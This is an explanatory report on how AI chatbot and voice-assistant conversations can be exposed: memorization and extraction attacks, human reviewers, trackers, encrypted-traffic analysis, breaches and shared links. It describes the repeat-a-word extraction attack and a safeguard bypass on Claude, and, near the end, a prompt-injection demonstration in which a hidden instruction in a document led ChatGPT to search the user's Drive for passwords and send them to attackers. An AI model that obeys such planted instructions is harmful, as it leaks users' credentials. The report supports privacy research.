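A model that has a 50% chance of predicting each token correctly has learned a lot about a passage but will almost never reproduce it. If the chance is 90% per token, a single attempt will probably still fail, but someone who tries a thousand times has a better than 99% chance of getting the whole passage at least once. Du and colleagues describe newer research that measures memorization by estimating the probability that a model will produce a passage, instead of checking whether one attempt produces it.

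A model can reproduce text it has memorized from its parameters, without access to the original training data. Anthropic correctly says that its models "do not store text like a database" and have no access to that data after training. But it also trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training, even when someone asks for it. This would be unnecessary if models never memorized personal data.

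### Why repetition matters

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, language models generated it, on average, about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Providers can therefore make a model much less likely to repeat a passage by removing duplicates before training.

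Text can also be repeated when training goes through the same data several times. Pre-training typically uses each text once, among a very wide variety of others, while fine-tuning uses much less data and often repeats it.

Du and colleagues reviewed membership inference attacks, which are attempts to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In careful tests on pre-training data, existing attacks did no better than random guessing. Attacks on fine-tuning data were markedly more successful. Attacks also worked on the preference data that companies use to teach models which replies people like.

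This matters for chats because a user who leaves the training setting on is more likely to be contributing to fine-tuning, the more vulnerable stage. The reassuring results about pre-training mostly concern web pages. Du and colleagues also expect attacks on pre-training data to improve. Some researchers already get better results by combining weak evidence from many sentences in a document, or by training hundreds of comparison models.

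### What researchers have extracted

Membership inference needs a text to test. In an extraction attack, the attacker gets the text itself out of the model.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early attack. The researchers had GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, generate hundreds of thousands of passages. They used statistical measures to choose 1,800 that the model had probably memorized, then checked those against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training data. GPT-2 had memorized 604 of them, some of which contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the memorized passages came from only one document, although the text was sometimes repeated many times within it.

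GPT-2 only continued text, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave like an assistant, which made this kind of attack much less effective. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it wrote other text instead, some of which came from its training data. For about $200 in API fees, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages that matched public web text word for word.

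Newer research has concentrated on books, partly because of copyright lawsuits. Du and colleagues cite work that recovered excerpts from models that anyone can download. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted text from commercial models, including about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its safeguards. Companies have released many newer models since then, but the experiment shows that training a model to be an assistant doesn't erase what it has memorized. Harry Potter is an extreme case because its text is repeated all over the internet, in quotations and entire copies.

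Speech recognition models can also memorize their training data. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, Amid, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) took audiobook recordings from a speech recognizer's training data and covered the names with noise. Although this should have made the names impossible to identify, the recognizer filled in the correct name 11.8% of the time, and some name from its training data 55.2% of the time.

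This experiment is closer to voice commands than the Harry Potter one, but the attackers already had the rest of the sentence. Someone with a recording of "message my brother, the results from Dr. ... are back" might recover the doctor's name, but couldn't easily discover that the woman had sent the message in the first place. Mireshghallah and Li also mention 2025 research in which prompts that sounded like a text, but shared none of its wording, got models to reproduce material such as song lyrics. Popular songs are also heavily repeated in training data.

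### How likely one person's chat is to resurface

For most individual conversations, the chance that a stranger will extract the text from a model is probably very small. For that to happen, the provider has to select the chat for training, its filters have to miss the personal details, and the model has to memorize them well enough to repeat them. Somebody then has to find a prompt that produces them and get past any safeguards. Even then, someone who reads "the patient's biopsy was clear" can't tell whether the patient is real or made up.

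Outsiders can't reliably estimate this chance. Du and colleagues note that most leading companies don't disclose where their training data comes from, and no outside researcher can search the chats that trained a commercial model. Nasr and colleagues could count only passages that they found on the public web. If ChatGPT had also repeated part of a private conversation, their method would have missed it.

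The risk depends heavily on what is in the chat. The hospital's standard paragraph about booking a follow-up appointment may be in thousands of patients' uploads, so a model could well memorize it, but that would harm nobody. The woman's own result might appear once or a few times. Unless the provider removes duplicates, a freelancer who pastes the same CV, with a home address and phone number, into 200 conversations is worse off because those private details are repeated. So is a company whose employees all paste the same confidential text into their personal accounts.

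### Do other harms matter more?

Mireshghallah and Li argue, for two main reasons, that other harms are more pressing than memorization. They consider word-for-word leaks of pre-training data "overrated", at least for text that appeared fewer than four times. They also point out that breaches and lawsuits can expose a complete conversation. Yet 48.4% of the papers they counted dealt with models repeating their training data, and only 2.0% with leaks through AI agents.

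The second argument is convincing. Someone who extracts text from a model gets fragments and usually can't choose whose, while someone who steals a database of chats gets whole conversations, perhaps with account names attached, and can search them for a particular person.

The first argument is weaker for chats because it is about pre-training. Mireshghallah and Li themselves describe memorization during fine-tuning as a real and understudied risk, partly because fine-tuning commonly includes user data. The threshold of four appearances is also less reliable than it sounds. They cite Carlini and colleagues for it, but that study extracted passages from single documents, and a user can easily repeat a phone number several times in one long chat.

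A provider can fix a security flaw and delete chats it no longer needs, but it can't easily remove memorized text from a trained model. If people can download the model, the provider can't recall their copies either.

Even so, the bigger privacy risk of allowing training probably comes from how companies store and review the chats. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic keeps the conversation for five years instead of 30 days, which gives attackers and courts more time to obtain it. At Google, the setting that allows training also lets contractors read and rate some chats. These are better reasons for the woman to refuse than the small chance that Claude or Gemini will one day repeat her letter to a stranger.

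### Why deleting a chat doesn't change the model

When a user deletes a chat, the provider can find the record in its database and remove it. A model trained on the chat has no such record, because training slightly changed a large number of parameters that millions of other texts also changed. Engineers therefore can't simply find the chat's effect and subtract it.

The only certain way to remove a chat's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model without that chat. For a large model, this is far too expensive to do every time someone deletes a chat. Anthropic tells users that they can object to its use of their data or ask for deletion, but that these rights are limited and requests about training data are complex to carry out.

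Machine unlearning changes a finished model to make it forget particular text, which takes less computation than retraining the model without that text. A common approach trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable, while also training it on other text so that it stays useful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods that try to preserve a model's usefulness. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge that they should have forgotten. After quantization, a routine way of shrinking a model by storing its parameters less precisely, the share rose to 83%. The methods had apparently hidden much of the knowledge instead of removing it.

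A provider can also train the model to refuse requests for personal data, or filter its replies. These safeguards are easy to add and block most casual requests, but the text may still be in the model, and the "poem" attack got past safeguards of this kind.

Limiting memorization during training is more reliable. Differential privacy caps how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise, so training is almost as likely to produce a given model with that example as without it. Du and colleagues consider this an effective defense but note that it can make models less useful. The company also has to decide whether an example is a single chat or everything from one user. Capping the influence of each chat gives only weak protection to someone who has repeated the same secret in 50 chats, so capping the influence of each user would be safer.

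Without such measures, a chat stays in a provider's products until the provider retires every model that learned from it, so the timing of a deletion matters. Anthropic doesn't use deleted conversations for future training, so later models won't learn from the woman's chat if she deletes it before the next training run begins. If she deletes it a week after the run has started, her letter can affect the new model for as long as people use it.

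## People who listen to recordings and read chats

An employee or contractor may listen to a recording or read a chat before the company uses it to improve a model. Opting out of training stops some of this human review, but not all.

### What the reviewers do

Much of the review work for voice assistants is checking transcripts. If a speech recognizer turns "message my brother" into "message my mother", the software usually can't tell it made a mistake. Somebody has to listen to the recording and type what the user said, so that engineers can use the correction to test or train the recognizer. Apple's reviewers also judged whether the user had meant to wake Siri and whether Siri's response was appropriate, according to Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019).

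Reviewers of chatbot conversations mostly rate the replies. Google has them look for low-quality, inaccurate or harmful answers. OpenAI's contractors also check for condescension, emojis and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Users' ratings are unreliable for detecting sycophancy, because people may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that flatters them.

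Companies also have people investigate abuse. Software may flag a question about poisons, but a person may have to read the whole conversation to tell whether the user is planning a crime or writing a detective novel.

As of December 2, 2026, OpenAI says its staff and contractors may access personal users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or fix problems, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these purposes. Similarly, turning off Google's Keep activity setting stops reviews meant to improve Google's services, but reviewers may still read chats to protect Google, its users and the public.

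### How a chat reaches a reviewer

The details differ between companies, but the process usually goes roughly like this:

1. **Selection.** The company takes a sample of stored chats or recordings, or picks ones that software has flagged or users have rated.
2. **Separation from the account.** Software removes the username, email address or account number attached to the chat.
3. **Filtering.** At some companies, another program looks for personal details in the text itself and removes or masks them.
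4. **Review.** The reviewer sees what is left, often with some background information, and grades it against written guidelines.
5. **Storage.** The company keeps the reviewed chat along with the grade, sometimes for much longer than the original.

Reviewers often need background information to do their job. If somebody says "call Siobhan" and Siri calls Shannon, a reviewer can't tell what went wrong without knowing which names are in the phone's contacts. Apple therefore lets reviewers see contact names and installed apps when these are relevant to a request. This makes the grades more accurate but also gives reviewers more clues about who the user is.

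### What contractors heard in 2019

Many owners of voice assistants learned about human review from the news in 2019. Smith (2025) recalls three of the reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon employees and contractors around the world listened to Alexa recordings and transcribed them. The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard extremely sensitive material from Siri users, and that Apple had "no specific procedures to deal with sensitive recordings". Vice's Motherboard found that Microsoft's contractors often heard children whose Xbox consoles had started recording by accident.

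In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor. About 150 of them had started without anyone saying the wake word, and some contained enough information for VRT to find the people speaking.

Apple replied that its reviewers had checked less than 0.2% of Siri requests. The share of users who had a request reviewed could be much higher, because each user makes many requests. If the true figure was 0.1% and Apple chose requests at random, someone who used Siri ten times a day would have had three or four requests reviewed in a year on average, and about a 97% chance of having at least one reviewed.

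The companies changed their practices within months. Amazon let Alexa customers opt out of human review. Google paused its reviews and later resumed them only for people who had agreed to have their recordings saved and reviewed. Apple suspended its program and apologized. It said it would stop keeping recordings by default, review recordings only from users who opted in, and let only its own employees listen to them. It also said it would work to delete recordings that began by accident.

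Apple's changes were stronger than Amazon's because most people never change a default setting, but they applied only to audio recordings. MacRumors' *Apple Will Continue to Review Computer-Generated Siri Transcripts Regardless of Opt-In Status* (2019) reported that Apple would keep reviewing transcripts from users who had not opted in, and that the only way to avoid this was to turn Siri off.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

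The reports also led to US class-action lawsuits that accused the companies of recording people without permission and sharing the recordings. In a settlement filed at the end of 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million. People who had owned a Siri device between September 17, 2014 and the end of 2024 could claim up to $20 per device, for up to five devices, if they swore that Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation. Apple also agreed to confirm that it had deleted the Siri recordings it collected before October 2019.

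In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle similar claims about Google Assistant. The settlement covers people who, since May 2016, bought Google's devices or had their speech recorded by the Assistant by mistake.

Both companies denied wrongdoing, so the settlements don't establish what happened to any particular recording. The payments were small for companies of this size. Apple's promise about deleting old recordings probably matters more than a $20 payment to someone whose medical conversation was recorded.

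### What Apple's setting does now

Apple now asks iPhone users whether to turn on "Improve Siri and Dictation". The table combines Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (February 2026 version), which describes what happens by default, with its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* (October 2026 version).

| | Setting off | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of Siri requests | Apple doesn't store them | Apple may keep them for up to two years |
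| Transcripts of Siri requests | Apple may keep them for up to two years | Apple may keep them for up to two years |
| Dictated text | Apple doesn't store it | Apple may keep it for up to two years |
| What reviewers may check | Some Siri transcripts | Some recordings and transcripts |
| Reviewed samples | Apple may keep them beyond two years | Apple may keep them beyond two years |

With the setting off, if the woman with the hospital letter asks Siri to tell her brother that the results are back, Apple may keep the transcript and a reviewer may read it. If she instead dictates the same words in the messaging app with the keyboard's microphone button, Apple doesn't store them.

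Apple promises that only its employees listen to recordings, but it does not promise that only employees read transcripts. In 2019, it labelled a device's requests with the same random identifier for six months, so someone with access to the data could have linked one person's requests over that period. The identifier now changes several times an hour, which makes this harder.

### Project Lily

On September 14, 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations under the code name Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) is based on leaked internal documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who works with them. The contractors rate ChatGPT's replies and can see whole conversations.

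Much of the work concerns tone. Under the guidelines, reviewers should mark down replies in which ChatGPT pretends to be human, for example by starting a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". Another goal is to reduce sycophancy. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame an overly flattering ChatGPT model for users' suicides. The work reportedly pays more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the rules keep changing and often contradict each other. Separate teams look for threats and self-harm, according to Tech Times UK.

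The reviewers who read ChatGPT conversations don't see usernames. But Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that a summary of the user's "memories" can appear above the prompt. It sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. So even if a user asks only about a recipe, the reviewer might learn that they have been asking about an inherited illness.

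OpenAI told 404 Media that it first tries to remove personal information with a model called Privacy Filter, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. According to OpenAI's description, the filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. For example, "ask Jordan about the lease" gives little indication of whether Jordan is a friend or a large property company.

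404 Media also asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. Its current help page says that people may read chats and asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. It also says that "a limited number" of people have access, which few readers would take to mean hundreds of contractors. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's page on how it trains on chats didn't mention human readers. European law makes the company that collects the data responsible for informing users.

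OpenAI hasn't published how many chats the contractors read, but the scale can be roughly estimated. If 500 reviewers each read 2,000 chats a week, which is fast but in line with what one of Meta's contractors has described, they would read a million chats a week in total. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so that is about one chat per 900 users each week, and an average user would have roughly a 6% chance of having a chat read in a year. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, and heavy users are presumably more likely to have a chat selected. Most conversations are probably never read by anyone at OpenAI, but users can't tell which ones are.

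### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models when users allow training. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company removes the user's ID before any review and gives access only to a small number of people involved in training.

Google is more direct with users. It displays a notice in Gemini that people review some saved chats, and warns users on its privacy page not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside contractors. Specially trained teams also review the chats that Google collects when users send feedback.

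These are the companies' own descriptions of their practices. Leaked documents let outsiders compare OpenAI's description with the actual work, and they revealed the memory summary, which most users could hardly have guessed from the help page. Comparable documents from Anthropic or Google might also reveal surprises, or they might show that those companies' reviewers see less.

### Why removing the username isn't enough

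In August 2025, Business Insider published interviews with four contractors who had reviewed chats with Meta's AI assistant. They worked through two companies, Alignerr and Outlier, and said they repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. According to *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025), one said that more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week contained personal information. Two had seen selfies that users had sent to the chatbot.

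Some of this information came from Meta, which placed personal data next to the chat history. Meta could have left that data out, although the reviewers may have needed some of it. A Meta spokesperson told Smith that contractors may access certain personal information in personalization projects, where they presumably judge whether a reply suits the particular user.

The rest of the personal information came from what users wrote, so removing their usernames doesn't remove it. People flirted with the chatbot, talked about problems in their lives, and mentioned where they lived and what they did for work. A filter can catch phone numbers fairly easily because they follow a pattern, but it is much harder to remove the details of someone's life without making the conversation useless to the reviewer.

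Ordinary details can identify someone when combined. Suppose a filter removes the woman's name, date of birth and patient number, but the chat still shows her mother's illness and that she teaches at a primary school in a town with 300 primary school teachers. If one in a hundred of those teachers has a mother with that illness, only about three people fit the description. A contractor in another country would have no reason to work out who she is, but a colleague or neighbor who came across the chat might recognize her immediately.

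Four contractors are too few to show how common the problem is across all of Meta's reviews. Two of them had also worked for other clients and found personal data more often in Meta's projects, so it would be unwise to apply the "more than half" figure to OpenAI or Google. Meta says it limits what contractors see and has strict rules for handling personal data. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) nevertheless classed the case as harm that had already happened, because the contractors had seen the information.

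Images and video are even harder to make anonymous. In February 2026, workers at Sama, a Kenyan company that labelled data for Meta, told reporters they had seen intimate footage from people's Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the report appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Whatever Meta's reason, this may discourage other contractors from talking to journalists, and much of what the public knows about human review came from contractors who did so.

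### How long reviewed chats last

Companies often keep reviewed chats after the user deletes the originals. The table gives the rules for personal accounts. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* is the source for that company's rules.

| Content | How long the company may keep it | What happens if the user deletes the chat or history | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, reviewed Gemini chats | Up to three years | Google keeps the reviewed copy | May 2026 |
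| OpenAI, chats already de-identified and separated from the account | No stated limit | The usual 30-day deletion doesn't apply | December 2026 |
| Apple, reviewed Siri requests | Beyond two years, with no stated limit | The deletion option covers transcripts on the device | October 2026 |
| Anthropic, chats that the user allows for training | Up to five years, de-identified | Anthropic leaves the chat out of future training | Undated |
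| Anthropic, chats flagged as breaking its rules | Up to two years | Anthropic may still keep the chat | Undated |

Google also keeps data related to a reviewed chat, such as the user's language, device type and location information. If a reviewer reads the woman's chat about her letter in January 2027 and she deletes it from her account in February, Google could still have the text in late 2029.

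Google says that deleting account activity doesn't delete reviewed chats because they are no longer connected to the user's account. This separation protects the user, because someone reading the chats can't simply look up her name in the account records. But it also prevents her from getting a chat deleted, even if the text could still identify her to a reader.

Deleting a chat can help if no one has selected it for review yet. The companies don't tell users when a chat is selected, so users can't know whether they deleted it in time.

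## How stored conversations reach advertisers, attackers and courts

A provider chooses its reviewers, but it has less control over some other ways conversations get out. Advertising companies can collect them through code on the chatbot's web page, and eavesdroppers can guess at their contents from encrypted traffic. Thieves can copy stored chats, and courts can order their disclosure.

### Tracking code on chatbot websites

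Most commercial websites load trackers, which are small programs from other companies that count visitors, find faults or check whether an ad led to a sale. A tracker runs in the visitor's browser and can read parts of the page, and on a chatbot's website much of the page is the user's conversation.

For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues opened accounts with 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and recorded what the browser sent until the reply was complete. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen sent out the conversation's web address or identification number, which lets the recipient recognize the same chat again but doesn't reveal its words.

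Three services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a "session replay" tool, which reconstructs what a visitor saw so that a site's designers can study it. Genspark also sent the whole question to Google Maps to show a map.

Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. However, Gemini sent the page title to Google Analytics, which the researchers didn't count as an outside company because Google owns both. This way of counting makes a chatbot look better if its owner is in the advertising business.

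In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) tested 42 services in May 2026, including 17 built for education, health or legal questions. On the general chatbots, they created an account, asked about the weather, asked for a dentist in a new chat, and then switched between the two chats. Of the 42 services, 21 sent the conversation's title to trackers and nine sent the exact prompt.

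The extra steps mattered because trackers routinely read web page titles, which can reveal what a chatbot conversation is about. A chatbot usually sums up each conversation in a few words, and many also use this summary as the page title. The title of a shop's web page might be "Men's Running Shoes", while a chatbot's might be "Mother's illness and genetic testing".

A chatbot often writes a conversation's title only after its first reply, so a test with a single prompt can miss leaks of it. Bekos and colleagues repeated individual actions on nine services, using a browser that logged what each script read. Six services leaked a title or prompt when the user submitted a question, but all nine did when the user returned to an earlier chat. On Writesonic, even deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

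Some trackers could also link conversations to specific users. In 15 of the 21 services that leaked titles or prompts, a single company received both the conversation data and the user's email address. AI Lawyer, a legal chatbot, sent the two together to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Some services first turned the address into a hash, a code computed from it. This offers little protection against a company that already has the address, because it can compute the same code and look for a match.

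The researchers could see what the trackers received, but not what the companies did with it. Google or Meta might discard a chat title without using it, but the user has no way to check. Few people who ask a legal chatbot about their immigration status would expect an advertising company to receive the question.

#### Do private modes help?

Private modes seem to greatly reduce the data that outside companies receive. When Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test in the private or temporary chats that some chatbots offer, only three outside companies received any data, and the researchers found no conversation content or user identity in it.

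However, they started recording only after the private chat had begun. On Claude and Mistral's chatbot, a customer-support tool called Intercom received the user's name and email address as soon as the ordinary chat page loaded, even if the user never opened the tool. Someone who opens the ordinary page and then switches to a private chat may already have sent Intercom these details.

#### How far the results go

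The two studies don't always agree about particular services. For example, Jazlan and colleagues found that Claude put a keyword from the prompt in the page title, which Intercom then collected, but Claude isn't among the 21 services that Bekos and colleagues found leaking titles. Bekos and colleagues searched for complete titles and prompts, so they may have missed a single word. The websites may also have changed between the tests.

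Both studies covered websites, not phone apps, and used only a few prompts. The larger one used free accounts in the United States and accepted all tracking requests, so a European who refuses cookies might get a different result.

Companies can fix these leaks fairly easily. Bekos and colleagues found that ChatGPT was sending conversation titles to Meta and Grok was sending them to Google, but both companies removed the trackers during the study. TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings after the researchers reported the problem. Users have also filed class-action complaints against OpenAI and Perplexity, alleging that trackers passed on information about their conversations.

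### Advertising on purpose

The leaks through page titles look mostly accidental. The chatbot companies installed ordinary website tools without accounting for the private conversations on their pages. Some companies also deliberately use conversations for advertising.

**Meta AI.** Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to help choose the posts and ads it shows them on services such as Facebook and Instagram. When Meta announced the change, the only way to opt out was not to use the AI. The change initially did not apply in the European Union, the UK or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads. A question about a test result should fall under the health exception. It is less clear whether Meta's software would classify a question about where to buy a car with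 room for a wheelchair as a health topic.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 with adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. It matches ads to the current conversation and, if the user allows personalization, to earlier chats. At the start of the test, OpenAI said that advertisers would not see conversations, only totals such as views and clicks, and that it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as health or politics. This arrangement reveals much less to advertisers than a tracker that copies the prompt. But if an advertiser shows an ad only to people who ask about divorce, it can infer that anyone who clicks on the ad asked about divorce.

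Amazon told reporters in 2022 that purchases and songs people request through Alexa can influence the ads they see, just as purchases on its website can. In July 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that ads might eventually appear in conversations with Alexa+.

Umar Iqbal and colleagues published the best-known experiments on Alexa and advertising in 2023. They used Alexa skills on particular topics to give each Echo account a different set of apparent interests. Then they visited websites where advertisers bid automatically to show each visitor an ad, and compared the bids with those for an account without that history. Some bids were up to 30 times higher. They also found that Amazon inferred people's interests from their use of Alexa and targeted ads based on those interests.

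Amazon disputed the conclusions and said it didn't share Alexa requests with advertising networks. The higher bids are good evidence that using the speaker affected advertising elsewhere, but they don't show that any advertiser received a recording or transcript, since an advertiser can pay more for "someone interested in cars" without learning what the person said. The experiments also predate Alexa+, so they are better evidence of what Amazon's system could do than of how it works today.

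### What an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted chats

Encryption hides the words of a chat from an internet provider or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, but they can still see when each piece of data travels and how big it is. TLS encryption adds a roughly constant amount of data to each piece, so longer text produces a bigger encrypted piece.

This matters for chatbots because they usually send a reply as they write it, sometimes one token at a time. An eavesdropper can therefore see a long series of packet sizes and pauses. Replies about the same subject tend to produce similar series, which software can learn to recognize.

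In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether classifiers could identify the topic of a question from encrypted traffic, using 28 models from several providers. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times, mixed with up to 11,716 questions on other subjects, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic. They kept some versions out of training to check that the classifiers had learned more than particular wordings. On a standard measure of how well a classifier finds rare cases, where 100% is perfect, the best classifier for each model scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models.

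For the same number of models, the researchers projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms.

This projection is uncertain because a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 ordinary questions could still plausibly have a true false-alarm rate as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, it would raise two or three false alarms in 10,000 ordinary conversations. If it also caught only 20% of the relevant conversations, it would raise about 13 false alarms for every correct one. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the research, says that the amount and variety of test data limit these estimates.

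A government that wants a list of people to watch more closely may tolerate a few false alarms, even though people flagged by mistake would be watched too. It could also combine evidence from several conversations by the same person.

#### The providers' fixes

Providers can make the sizes and timing less informative. McDonald and Bar Or tested three methods:

- **Padding** adds random text to each piece of the reply, so its size no longer matches the size of the real text.
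- **Batching** sends several tokens together, which gives the eavesdropper fewer measurements.
- **Injection** mixes in fake pieces of data. It typically doubles or triples the amount of traffic.

None of the defenses stopped the attack completely. Padding, for example, lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Even a gap that small can make a big difference when the topic is rare. A model that scored 93.4% in the main test had a projected precision of only 2.3% when the eavesdropper tried to catch 10% of the relevant conversations, so nearly all the alarms would have been false.

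OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Microsoft checked its own fix, a form of padding, and considered the remaining risk no longer practical. Other providers declined to make changes or never answered the researchers.

Later research is less reassuring about defenses. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found full defenses in only one of seven common ways of building a chatbot service. The researchers also tried to reconstruct whole conversations with medical and legal apps, not just identify the topic. Their system first used the victim's app as an ordinary customer would, collecting sample conversations and their traffic patterns. It then looked for samples similar to the victim's traffic and had language models write a plausible conversation that fitted the pattern.

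On average, the reconstructions recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation, though not necessarily 70% of the exact words. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if its meaning was at least 50% similar to the original, so a successful reconstruction could have the right illness but the wrong result. Zhang and colleagues also point out that most companies that build apps on someone else's model can't easily add padding. The woman who uses a small app to explain her hospital letter would therefore depend on the model provider's choices.

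In a newer test with broader categories, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used 60,000 exchanges with ten models to guess which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as summarizing or writing code. The classifier was right 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. But the researchers ran the models on their own server and used only 60 different prompts, so the result can't show how well the commercial providers' fixes work.

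AI agents may reveal more than simple chatbots, because searching the web, running code and making an image each produce a different traffic pattern. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used these patterns to identify which of 50 specialized agents someone was using, with 86.7% accuracy. They then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the correct occupational group was among the system's top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for three random guesses among the 12 groups.

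### What an eavesdropper can learn from voice commands

Voice commands can be easier to recognize from encrypted traffic, because many people say the same few things and the assistant often gives a predictable answer. In *Fingerprinting Encrypted Voice Traffic on Smart Speakers with Deep Learning* (2020), Wang, Kennedy and colleagues played 100 commands to an Amazon Echo in five computer-generated voices. Their software identified the command from the traffic 92.89% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. It was still right more than 81% of the time using only the traffic coming back from Amazon, so disguising the speaker's voice wouldn't have helped much.

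That attacker was on the home's Wi-Fi network and knew which traffic came from the speaker and that the command was one of the 100. Ahmed, Sabir and Das (2023), in *Spying through Your Voice Assistants*, tested a harder case, with an eavesdropper outside the home, where the assistant's traffic was mixed with that of a phone, laptop and television. Their software detected activations of the assistant with 99% accuracy, then identified the command or skill with about 77% to 80% accuracy. The researchers deliberately included some commands that could reveal a person's religion, sexual orientation or finances.

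These attacks work better for recognizing a known request than for discovering what someone said. An eavesdropper might tell that the woman had opened a particular health skill, but couldn't use this method to read "message my brother that the results are back" without having guessed that sentence and collected examples of it. Requests to Alexa+ may also be harder to recognize than requests to the old Alexa if its answers vary more, but that would need testing before anyone relied on it.

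A defense seems feasible. *PriVA-C* (Ahmed, Sabir and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sends an assistant's data at more regular rates, so that different commands look alike. In simulations, it cut the accuracy of the strongest attack from 89% to 13%. A version that protects only the traffic to Amazon's main voice service cut it to 19% in simulations and about 26% on a real device.

In a test with 25 people, one setting of the lighter version of PriVA-C seemed as fast as ordinary Alexa, though it used 76% more data. Amazon would have to pay for its share of that extra traffic on millions of devices. PriVA-C is a research prototype built with Amazon's developer tools, and Echo owners can't switch it on.

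### Breaches, shared links and malicious documents

An attacker who gets into a provider's storage can read conversations directly instead of guessing their contents as an eavesdropper must. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories in readable form and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz's discovery doesn't establish whether anyone else had copied the data first.

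This was an elementary mistake, and larger companies may well be better protected. But encrypting the chats on their way to DeepSeek did not prevent it, and only chats that DeepSeek hadn't kept were certain to be safe.

People can also publish conversations without fully realizing it. ChatGPT users can share a chat by creating a link that anyone who has it can open. In 2025, OpenAI added a checkbox that let search engines find a shared chat. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google had indexed thousands of these chats, some containing personal details about subjects such as mental health. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so and worked to get the chats out of search results.

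Users had to tick the box themselves, so this wasn't a breach in the usual sense, but OpenAI concluded that the feature made it too easy to share things by accident. The woman might send her brother a link to a chat about their mother's illness because it is quicker than explaining the result. She would probably take "anyone with the link" to mean "my brother". Removing a page from Google doesn't delete copies that other people have already made.

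A third kind of exposure, called prompt injection, starts with a file that someone else has written. The file and the user's request end up in the same prompt, so a model can follow a sentence in the file as if the user had written it. This is much more dangerous when the assistant can also search the user's email or files.

In August 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT when it was connected to a Google Drive account. They prepared a document with hidden instructions. When the user asked ChatGPT to summarize it, the assistant instead searched the user's other files for passwords to software services and sent them to the researchers. The user didn't have to click on anything suspicious. Zenity had reported the problem to OpenAI, which blocked the method.

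The researchers ran the demonstration under controlled conditions, and it doesn't show that criminals had used the same trick. Blocking one method doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. If the woman's assistant can search her entire inbox, a malicious file can get the assistant to look for the hospital letter, even if the file contains nothing about her.

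### The New York Times case

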